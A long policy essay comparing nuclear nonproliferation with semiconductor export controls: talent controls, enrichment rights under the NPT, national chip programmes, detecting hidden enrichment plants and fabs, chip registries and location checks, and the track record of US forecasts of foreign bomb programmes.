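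Seven experts surveyed in 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, ranked skilled people as the main bottleneck for China's chip industry. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could have changed the order. The experts also answered before the American controls of October 2022 made foreign equipment much harder to get, so machines might well rank higher today.

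A few recruits can reproduce parts of a lithography machine, and they seem to have done so for the light source. To build the whole machine, China would need enough experienced people from ASML, Zeiss and other suppliers to train everyone else. Liang's record at SMIC is an encouraging example for the Chinese government, but he joined a company that already had working fabs and could buy its tools from the same suppliers as TSMC.

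### What controls on people have achieved

Governments tried early on to contain centrifuge knowledge. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent three chemists to West Germany to learn about centrifuges and tried to buy three of them. The occupation authorities blocked the sale at Washington's request, but Brazil obtained the centrifuges a few years later. By 1960 a State Department expert was not particularly concerned, because the machines were slightly obsolete and he doubted that Brazil could develop them far enough to make weapons.

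The 1960 secrecy agreement between the United States and its European allies came too late to hide the basic centrifuge, because Zippe's work in Virginia had been unclassified and its progress reports included diagrams. British experts pointed out that other countries could use published research to build inefficient centrifuges that would still produce highly enriched uranium. John McCone, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, also doubted that secrecy would work but thought it was "worth trying". Zippe turned down an offer to join the secret American programme and went back to European industry.

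The agreement protected later, better designs until Khan got into the Dutch programme through a contractor. The Dutch government then tightened security, but Germany did not learn from the Dutch experience and had its own leak, to Iraq, also through an outside firm. After this second leak, an investigation found no evidence that Urenco's own staff had passed technology to outsiders, and the company sharply limited what consultants and contractors could see.

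Chip companies rely more on contracts and lawsuits, which often work too slowly. In August 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled for TSMC and barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By the time of the ruling, he had been there for four years and Samsung's 14 nm chips were already on sale. Non-compete terms usually last a year or two. That is a long time in a race between two chipmakers, but developing an EUV machine takes much longer. The terms also don't stop engineers who have already retired.

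ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. The engineer filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. ASML has trouble enforcing its staff's confidentiality agreements abroad, and European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. The company restricts EUV information to selected employees. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) suggested that the recruitment was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch government is working on rules that would require universities and research institutes to screen staff who handle sensitive technology.

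The US restrictions of October 2022 had a faster effect than lawsuits against individuals could, because they applied to everyone with an American passport or residence permit. Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, and American toolmakers pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory. Chinese fabs lost many support engineers at once.

Individuals can get around the American rule by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been an American citizen, but the company's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese. China officially forbids dual citizenship, yet two people familiar with its recruitment told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and kept their existing ones. The rule covers only Americans, so it does not apply to a Chinese-born engineer who spent a career at ASML in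 the Netherlands and never lived in the United States.

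## Enrichment rights and national chip programmes

A government that wants to enrich uranium can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty in support. The treaty bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, and in return Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Iran says this right covers enrichment, and Saudi Arabia and South Korea want the United States to accept enrichment on their soil. No treaty grants or limits a right to make advanced chips, so a government that wants to make them needs no such argument.

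### What Article IV promises

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", as long as a country keeps its promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It also requires members to share equipment and information as fully as possible, but it does not mention enrichment.

People who read Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty narrowly point out that the negotiators rejected proposals, including one from Spain, to promise members the entire technology of reactors and fuels. Those rejections show that exporters have no duty to sell enrichment plants, but they don't show that the treaty bars a country from building its own. William Foster, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not break the treaty if it was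 under safeguards. In 2013 the Obama administration still denied that the treaty contained a right to enrich, but two years later it agreed to let Iran enrich uranium.

The broad reading fits the text better, since nothing in the treaty forbids enrichment, but the UN Security Council can order a particular country to stop. According to Vetogate's *إيران* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said in November that the treaty guaranteed the country's right to enrich and that Iran would not give it up. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports that the Iranian mission in Vienna said no binding international instrument sets a 3% ceiling. This is true but leaves out the main legal problem, which is that earlier Security Council resolutions required Iran to suspend enrichment entirely. Western governments say these resolutions came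 back into force with the sanctions in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China reject that.

The outgoing UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has suggested that the United States accept Iran's civilian enrichment in exchange for Iran reopening the Strait of Hormuz (The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens*).

### What it costs to enrich at home

A 1,000-megawatt reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 4.5% uranium-235 takes about 125,000 SWU. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes some 5,400 SWU, starting from natural uranium, so a plant that can supply one reactor could instead make enough for 23 bombs a year. If the plant started with a year's supply of uranium already enriched for the reactor, it could make enough for about 33 bombs, in theory in less than six months.

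An enrichment plant too small to pose a weapons danger can supply little reactor fuel. The 2015 nuclear deal left Iran with a capacity of about 4,600 separative work units (SWU) a year, less than 4% of what one large reactor needs.

Enrichment accounts for no more than 5% of the total cost of nuclear electricity, according to Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, so paying triple the market price would add at most 10%. At an illustrative $200 per SWU, enrichment for the reactor costs $25 million a year, or about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour generated. Tripling the price adds 0.6 cents, or about 8% if the electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in total.

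Opponents of new enrichment plants conclude that a country with a few reactors should import its fuel, while supporters consider a domestic plant cheap insurance. The extra $50 million a year in this example is about the value of one month of the reactor's output, so the plant would pay for itself if it prevented a month's shutdown every year. Shutdowns seem unlikely to be that frequent. A utility worried about its supplier could also keep a spare year's fuel. If that fuel costs $85 million, the interest at 5% is a little over $4 million a year, far less than the extra $50 million for a domestic plant.

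A stockpile protects against a short dispute but not a permanent break with the supplier. The nuclear fuel market has been reliable, mostly because buyers and sellers have been on good terms. Iran, however, invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution.

The dispute is about fairness as well as money and reliability, so cheaper fuel alone would not settle it. Acton counts fourteen states that operate enrichment plants, not all of which have nuclear weapons. Countries without enrichment plants object that the treaty already lets five members keep nuclear weapons, and they see a ban on new plants as a second privilege for states that already enrich.

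### Why fuel banks have had little effect

A fuel bank is a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA has kept one in Kazakhstan since 2019, with enough material to run a large reactor for about three years. Russia and the United States have set up their own reserves. No country that lost its supplier is publicly known to have used any of them.

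Most customers are content with their existing contracts. Those most likely to lose their supply may not qualify for the IAEA's bank, which serves only countries with no unresolved safeguards problems and so would currently exclude Iran. The bank holds uranium hexafluoride, so a buyer would also have to find a company willing to make it into fuel for its type of reactor.

Many developing countries also suspected that fuel banks were a way to make them sign away their rights under Article IV. The IAEA therefore does not ask countries that use its fuel bank to give up enrichment. That made the bank acceptable, but it also lets a country use the bank and still build centrifuges.

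The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's fuel bank existed, and runs its reactors on imported fuel. It wanted electricity and American cooperation, and ordinary fuel contracts were enough. But it also obtained a promise that if Washington gave another Middle Eastern country better terms, the Emirates could ask for the same.

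### Japan and South Korea

Japan is the only country without nuclear weapons that has large plants for both enrichment and reprocessing. Its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho uses French technology. Construction began in 1993, and in 2024 the owner postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. Rokkasho could separate up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for about 1,000 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg per bomb.

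Japan's energy case for reprocessing is now weak. The government says the country has few energy resources and should reuse what is in its spent fuel, but Japan already owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and few of its reactors can burn plutonium fuel. The United States gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess in 1988, and withdrawing it would seriously insult an ally that has accepted close inspection for decades.

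South Korea wants similar treatment. It imports all the enriched uranium for its 26 reactors, and its storage pools for used fuel are filling up. After a summit in October 2025, the United States said it supported a process that would lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The two governments opened formal negotiations in June 2026 (Park, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*, 2026). The next round was due in July, but late that month it still had no date, and South Korea's foreign minister asked Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to speed up the talks (IANS, *South Korean FM urges faster progress in talks with Rubio*, 2026). The two governments were still discussing changes to their nuclear agreement in September (Yonhap, *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements*, 2026).

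The United States has some reason to be cautious about South Korean enrichment. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated a little plutonium, and polls regularly find that around 70% of South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons. The United States would prefer to supply the enriched uranium itself. A US official said in Seoul in October that it had invested about $3 billion in enrichment capacity for reactors at home and abroad (Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). This investment will not be a convincing guarantee of supply for some time, because the United States cannot yet enrich enough uranium for its own reactors.

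### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States announced a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia on 22 July 2026. The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reports that it permits enrichment and reprocessing, unlike the US agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), an editorial published that week, argued that the deal strengthened South Korea's case for the same rights.

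AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that before Saudi Arabia could get an enrichment plant, the two countries would spend two years studying whether one makes commercial sense. The agreement would last 30 years and could allow enrichment up to 20%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). That level is well above what ordinary power reactors need, and reaching it takes most of the enrichment work required to produce weapon-grade uranium.

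Under the proposed U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement, Saudi Arabia would not have to accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. A separate arrangement would cover only sites where the two countries work together. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that inspectors could not visit undeclared sites or a centrifuge laboratory without uranium. It also says the United States has never given enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons. Saudi officials have said their country would acquire a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

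One possibility is a plant that Americans build and run. Urenco's centrifuges in the United States and France already operate under a "black box" arrangement, which keeps the plant's operator from learning secret details of the design. A host government could still seize the plant.

If Kemp is right that most countries can develop a basic centrifuge themselves, leaked designs are less dangerous than the reason a lawful enrichment programme would give Saudi Arabia to train specialists and buy equipment. Exporters find it much harder to refuse an ordinary industrial part to a buyer with a declared civilian plant than to one for which any centrifuge work would look like a weapons programme.

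The Trump administration argues that the safeguards are adequate, and American involvement would probably give Washington more influence than if Riyadh bought its reactors from Russia or China. But the agreement would also make Iran less likely to give up enrichment. AGSI expects it to take effect in December. Two Democratic senators who call it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" expected a vote within days on blocking it (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). If both houses passed their resolution, Trump could veto it. He has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but the text does not include that condition.

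### What national chip programmes have achieved

Governments announce chip programmes openly and compete to attract foreign companies.

| Programme | Started | Planned support | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China 2025 | 2015 | Several state funds | 70% of core components made at home by 2025 |
| India Semiconductor Mission | 2021 | About $10 billion | A domestic chip industry |
| US CHIPS Act | 2022 | $39 billion in factory subsidies, plus tax credits | About 20% of leading-edge logic by 2030 |
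| Rapidus, Japan | 2022 | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) | 2 nm mass production in 2027 |
| EU Chips Act | 2023 | €43 billion, public and private | 20% of world production by 2030 |

If the target applies to chips, as most analysts assume, China missed it by a wide margin. The research firm IC Insights calculated that factories in China made 16.7% of the chips the country used in 2021, by value. Chinese-owned companies made only 6.6%, because much of the output came from foreign firms' fabs. TechInsights later put the share made in China at about 23% for 2023. If it kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about 30% in 2025. The plan still helped to create a large industry. A percentage of total sales is also a poor measure of whether China can make the particular chips that export controls cover.

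The American programme has done better with leading-edge chips, mainly by paying companies that already knew how to make them. TSMC and Intel now both make advanced chips in Arizona. It's hard to say how much of this the subsidies caused, since TSMC's customers also wanted production outside Taiwan and Washington was threatening tariffs.

Rapidus is a bolder experiment because it began as a new company in a country whose most advanced logic fabs were many generations behind the leading edge. It licensed technology from IBM, installed an ASML EUV machine in December 2024 and showed working 2 nm transistors in July 2025. Because Japan has friendly relations with the suppliers, it did not have to develop its own EUV machine, which China is still trying to do. Rapidus is still a long way from mass production, and it also has to win customers from TSMC.

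The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2025 that the EU was very unlikely to reach 20%, citing a forecast of 11.7% for 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022. Intel cancelled a large fab in Magdeburg, Germany, a few months later. TSMC and three European companies are building a fab in Dresden, but it will make older types of chip, mostly for cars and industry. Europe's strongest position in the industry is still ASML.

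India has aimed lower. Of the ten projects its government had approved by August 2025, most were for packaging and testing. The main fab, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, is meant to make chips using 28 nm and older processes.

### Does a civilian purpose weaken the controls?

Inspectors can check a civilian explanation for enrichment by comparing the plant's size with the number of reactors it supplies, and the enrichment level with what those reactors burn. Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium did not fit a civilian explanation because no power station in the country needed it. Other governments can also reasonably ask why a country that could import its fuel wants its own enrichment plant.

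No similar test exists for a fab. The same 3 nm process makes phone processors and AI accelerators, and AI uses only a small share of the world's advanced logic. A government can build such a fab for ordinary reasons and later use it for AI. World Trade Organization rules restrict some subsidies but do not stop a country from making chips.

A civilian purpose therefore protects a domestic chip programme better than an enrichment programme, though it helps less with buying foreign chipmaking machines than with buying nuclear equipment. Exporters often have to connect a nuclear purchase with a weapons programme before they can refuse it, whereas the United States refuses advanced chip equipment to Chinese buyers even if they intend to make phones. This makes the chip rules easier to apply, but companies lose far more legitimate business.

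### Guaranteed supply as an alternative

Under a fuel guarantee, a supplier can provide low-enriched uranium for electricity without handing over the plant that could enrich it further. The uranium reduces the work needed to make a bomb, but the buyer would still need centrifuges. But the owner of an AI accelerator can use it for military work without further processing, so a guarantee of advanced chips would supply what the controls are meant to withhold.

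A chip reserve would also go out of date within a few years. The closest equivalent to imported fuel may be remote access to a foreign data centre, where the supplier keeps the chips and can cut off the service. That might suit a company that wants to run a chatbot, but it would hardly reassure a government that fears being cut off, and it would not provide the factories and jobs that some governments want.

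China set its targets in 2015, when its companies could still buy nearly any foreign chip, so its wish for self-sufficiency predates the export controls. The controls gave Chinese firms a stronger reason to buy domestic products, and reopening sales has not reversed this. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Japan and Europe would welcome a promise of supply from TSMC, but TSMC cannot guarantee deliveries through an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan.

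## Finding a hidden centrifuge plant and a hidden chip fab

Governments usually announce new chip fabs, but Iran kept both of its main enrichment plants secret for as long as it could. A centrifuge plant leaves few traces that outsiders can detect, whereas a large fab leaves many. Enriched uranium, however, is easier to detect than chips because it is radioactive.

### The traces each plant leaves

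A centrifuge plant draws about 160 watts per square metre of floor, roughly as much as a restaurant, while a gaseous diffusion plant draws about 10,000. Infrared cameras on satellites can detect a diffusion plant's heat, but a centrifuge plant looks no warmer than other buildings. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and hardly any uranium out. Instruments must be within a few kilometres to detect the little that escapes, so they are no use for searching a whole country.

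About 2,000 early-model centrifuges, fed with low-enriched uranium, could make about 90 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for three bombs. They could fit in a 500-square-metre building. At 160 watts per square metre, it would draw 80 kilowatts, only slightly more than half of what one Nvidia NVL72 system uses. Inspectors still don't know exactly where Iran's newest plant at Isfahan is, even though Iran told them about it.

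TSMC expected its first Arizona fab to need about 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of 119 megawatts and nearly 1,500 times as much as the small centrifuge plant. The fab also needs about 18,000 cubic metres of water a day before recycling. A large fab can use tens of thousands of cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, usually from a gas plant next door. TSMC planned more than 160,000 square metres of cleanroom at its main 5 nm site in Taiwan. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes monitoring fab construction as possible with today's technology, and adds that satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a fab has shut down.

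But these fabs supply the world market, and a secret one could be much smaller. Matching the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 125,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, each with two dies. At a 30% yield, SMIC gets about 23 working dies from a wafer, so the chips would require roughly 10,700 wafers. A fab could make them in a year by processing 900 a month, compared with the 20,000 a month TSMC originally planned for Arizona. If power use fell in proportion to output, the small fab would need about 5 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. If each wafer took 80 exposures, one of ASML's newest immersion machines could print a month's wafers in about nine days.

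Koopmanschap and Barten cited both size and complexity as reasons why nobody can currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips. Complexity seems the better reason, because even a fab that processes few wafers needs every type of machine. An EUV machine arrives in about 40 freight containers, and ASML's staff install and service it, so the company should know where each one is. Immersion machines are easier to divert because China already has hundreds, but they also need spare parts and regular servicing. A small fab would also struggle to improve its yield, because engineers learn by running large numbers of wafers.

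The toolmakers' sales and service records are therefore probably a better way to find a small fab than satellite images. The records will become less useful as Chinese fabs switch to domestic machines, because Aishengna has no reason to share its customer list with foreigners.

The cluster would be much harder to hide than the fab that supplied it. If each chip used as much power as in Huawei's CloudMatrix system, 125,000 910Cs would draw about 180 megawatts, more than 30 times as much as the small fab. Infrared images can reveal a data centre of that size, but they cannot show whether it runs AI or ordinary cloud services. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. An owner could also spread the chips over many sites, although this would make it harder to train one large model.

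### What safeguards catch at known sites

IAEA inspectors check a declared plant by accounting for its uranium. The uranium present at the start of a period, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal the uranium present at the end. Inspectors count and weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, seal stored material and install cameras. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under these safeguards. Iraq planned to do so in 1990 but never did.

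Nuclear material accounting is less precise at very large plants. If the measurements at Japan's Rokkasho plant were off by 1%, the uncertainty at full output would be 80 kg of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Cameras, seals and checks of the plant's layout help compensate for this.

Inspectors also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory analyse the particles, which can show how highly the uranium was enriched. In 2003, Iran renovated Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, before letting inspectors take samples, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In January 2023, an unannounced inspection at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. Samples then contained particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation. In both cases, inspectors already knew which building to visit.

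### Iraq, Natanz and Fordow

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and checked its declared material while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in neighbouring buildings. The IAEA could in theory ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators who designed this system around 1970 assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, and that most countries could not build all the necessary plants themselves. In Iraq, intelligence agencies did little better than the inspectors, since American analysts misjudged the purpose of the Tarmiya site.

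Iraq's programme led governments to create the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to tell the IAEA about more of their nuclear activities, including centrifuge manufacturing. It also lets inspectors visit nearly any location in those countries, usually at 24 hours' notice.

Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the Gulf War. Its routine work never provided the first lead to a site, although its measurements in North Korea had shown that the country's plutonium declaration was false. Israel had already bombed Syria's reactor before the IAEA heard about it.

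An Iranian opposition group usually gets the credit for exposing Natanz in 2002, but some analysts argue that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA. Safeguards rules at the time required Iran to declare a new plant only 180 days before uranium arrived, so it could legally build most of Natanz in secret. In September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, reportedly after learning that Western intelligence had found it. The American, French and British leaders announced the discovery a few days later. Intelligence agencies had found Fordow before it was finished, but routine inspections had missed both plants.

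It is hard to say how reliably tips and inspections together find hidden plants, because nobody can count the ones they missed. Baker thinks there are probably few successful secret bomb programmes, since a state that wants to deter its enemies has reason to reveal its weapons. That argument does not cover a state that has built a plant but not yet a bomb. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but it has hardly been tested outside Iran. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol in force had undeclared material or activities.

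### Chinese fabs hidden in plain sight

Outsiders can see a fab and still not know who owns it or what it makes. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned that Huawei had acquired at least two chip plants and was building at least three more under other companies' names. A plant with no visible connection to Huawei could buy American machines that Huawei could not. In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three sites in Shenzhen, all built since 2022 in a similar style. It reported that Huawei ran one and that the others belonged to the toolmaker SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure. Huawei has denied links with both companies.

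A company can also disguise a fab's purpose. US rules are stricter for fabs that make advanced chips, so a Chinese company can import machines for a building that officially makes older chips. SemiAnalysis reported in 2024 that an enclosed bridge at a SMIC complex connected two buildings under different restrictions. Wafers could cross the bridge for steps that needed restricted equipment.

SMIC's fabs were well known when it began making 7 nm chips, but satellite images cannot show how fine the patterns on a wafer are. TechInsights discovered the process in 2022 by taking apart a chip from a Bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. The chip was evidence of what the fab could make, much as a swipe sample is evidence of enrichment. TechInsights could get the chip only because the machine was sold to ordinary customers. If SMIC had supplied only Chinese government data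 centres, foreign analysts might have taken much longer to discover the process.

China's EUV prototype is enormous, but the public learned of it only when people who knew about the project talked to Reuters, months after the team had finished it.

### Keeping track of chips

Inspectors can count chips exactly, without the measurement errors that complicate plutonium accounts. But they have to find the chips first, and smugglers have had some success in hiding them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

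Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress on 1 December about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips were diverted to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Huang said in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). The interview took place behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two accounts. According to Gioino (*‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026), Huang's defence was that Nvidia did not know. If that is true, Nvidia could not tell where some of its chips went.

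Baker proposes an international register in which governments would record the identity and location of every advanced AI chip. Inspectors would pick chips from the register at random and ask data centres to show them. If M of the N registered chips are missing, one random check has a probability of 1 − M/N of finding nothing wrong. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors need

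n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

checks. The table applies this to the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted.

| Missing chips | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 460 |
| 10,000 | about 4,650 |
| 1,000 | about 46,500 |

A few hundred checks would therefore be enough to notice that a large training cluster had disappeared. Baker calculates that even with 2.5 billion chips in the world, inspectors could detect that 100,000 were missing with about 58,000 checks a year. But data centres lose and scrap hardware all the time, so inspectors would need to find several missing chips before they could accuse anyone.

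The register also has to be complete. Nobody can trace all the chips already sold, so it would be easier to start with new production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects chip registries to be feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nm in 2023. Baker suggests monitoring the gates of such fabs, as American and Soviet teams of 30 did at each other's missile factories to check outgoing shipments. At that rate, two dozen fabs would need about 700 monitors. The United States and Russia left this method out of their last arms treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

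*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes tracking key materials and verifying buyers' identities, so that chips have a documented chain of custody. The aim is to let governments halt dangerous AI training. Sastry and colleagues, who also discuss registries, warn that an oppressive government could misuse one.

Baker estimates that the computing interrupted by inspections would cost at most 0.006% of world output, about three times the equivalent figure for nuclear inspections. The IAEA carries out about 2,900 inspections a year, and its verification budget in 2022 was roughly $150 million. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than what governments have already done in nuclear arms control. This seems fair for declared fabs and data centres, but finding undeclared ones would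 still depend largely on intelligence agencies. Baker also acknowledges that governments are less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons.

Inspectors would also want to know what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a meter built into the chip to count its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A government with a good laboratory could tamper with such a meter, but tampering with thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. The study therefore proposes chips that show signs of tampering, like the IAEA's seals. Its ratings are one author's reading of published research. Sastry and colleagues were more sceptical about controlling chips remotely, which they called highly speculative.

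### Location checks and US law

Software could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

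*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the responses. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and has another device in Singapore respond in the chip's place. It also can't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent processors in an approved country and pass every check.

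The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). It has not become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among the bills expected to join the MATCH Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet settled the final text of that bill.

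Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version does not require location checks. The Commerce Department could instead choose "periodic" audits at the buyer's site, and would have a year to impose whichever method it picked. Rehman objects that an owner who knew the date of an audit could move chips beforehand. The nuclear record supports this objection, since inspectors needed an unannounced visit to catch the changes at Fordow.

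The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

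The Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Rewards might help find chips that smugglers have already moved to China, where the new owners are unlikely to install software that reports the chips' location to the US government.

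## Forecasts of how fast denied states would catch up

Governments use secrecy and export controls to delay other states, so they have to estimate how long those states will take to catch up. The United States has made such estimates about foreign nuclear weapons since 1945, and most of them can now be compared with what happened. It is still too early to check most forecasts about Chinese chipmaking.

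### US estimates of foreign bombs

As the Second World War ended, US intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it. Six weeks before the Soviet test of August 1949, US intelligence still thought a Soviet bomb was at least two years away, according to the Jewish Policy Center.

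Houghton's later book on the subject blames the way American intelligence was organised. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Groves had central control of efforts to track Germany's bomb project, but nobody had the same control of efforts to track the Soviet project. Soviet spies had also obtained the American design, so an estimate based only on Soviet science and industry was bound to predict too late a date.

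The table compares some of the main estimates with what happened. They are from US intelligence, except the one for Pakistan, which is from an American study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter.

| Country | Estimate | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Late 1940s: bomb most likely in 1953 | Test in August 1949 | Four years too late |
| China | December 1960: test most likely in 1963 | Test in October 1964 | A year too early |
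| China | August 1964: test probably not before 1965 | Test in October 1964 | Months too late |
| India | October 1965: test probable within a few years | Test in May 1974 | Several years too early |
| Pakistan | 1977: bomb possible in four years | Able to build one by the mid-1980s | A few years too early |
| Iraq | Before 1991: bomb still distant | Programme much further along than the CIA thought | Too late |
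| Iraq | October 2002: bomb likely between 2007 and 2009 | No active programme | Too early |
| Iran | 1992: bomb possible by 2000 | No known bomb by December 2026 | Too early |
| Iran | 2007: able to make enough highly enriched uranium between 2010 and 2015 | Two to three months from it by 2013 | About right |

In August 1964, American analysts saw that China's test site was nearly ready, but they expected no test that year because they thought China was short of plutonium. China did test a bomb that year, using highly enriched uranium from a plant whose progress the analysts had underestimated.

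The 2007 estimate on Iran is famous for a different judgement, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions* describes how the argument over that sentence drew attention away from a footnote that excluded Iran's declared enrichment from the definition of "weapons program". Zegart adds in *Understanding New Nuclear Threats* that US intelligence never retracted the main findings.

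Some estimates cannot be scored. CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* points out that many have the form "if this happens, that will probably follow", and the condition never comes about. One example is an estimate that Japan could build a bomb within a year of deciding to do so.

### Were the estimates usually too early or too late?

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published the best-known count of these errors in 2014 as *Misestimation*. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It finds that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, it overestimated nine of the 16 programmes, including those of Libya, North Korea and Iran.

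Montgomery and Mount mainly blame policy for overestimates. For example, warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s as its relations with Washington got worse, and analysts said it had stepped up a secret enrichment effort. Montgomery doubted this claim in 2010, but later that year North Korea showed American visitors a working centrifuge plant, so the analysts may not have overestimated the effort.

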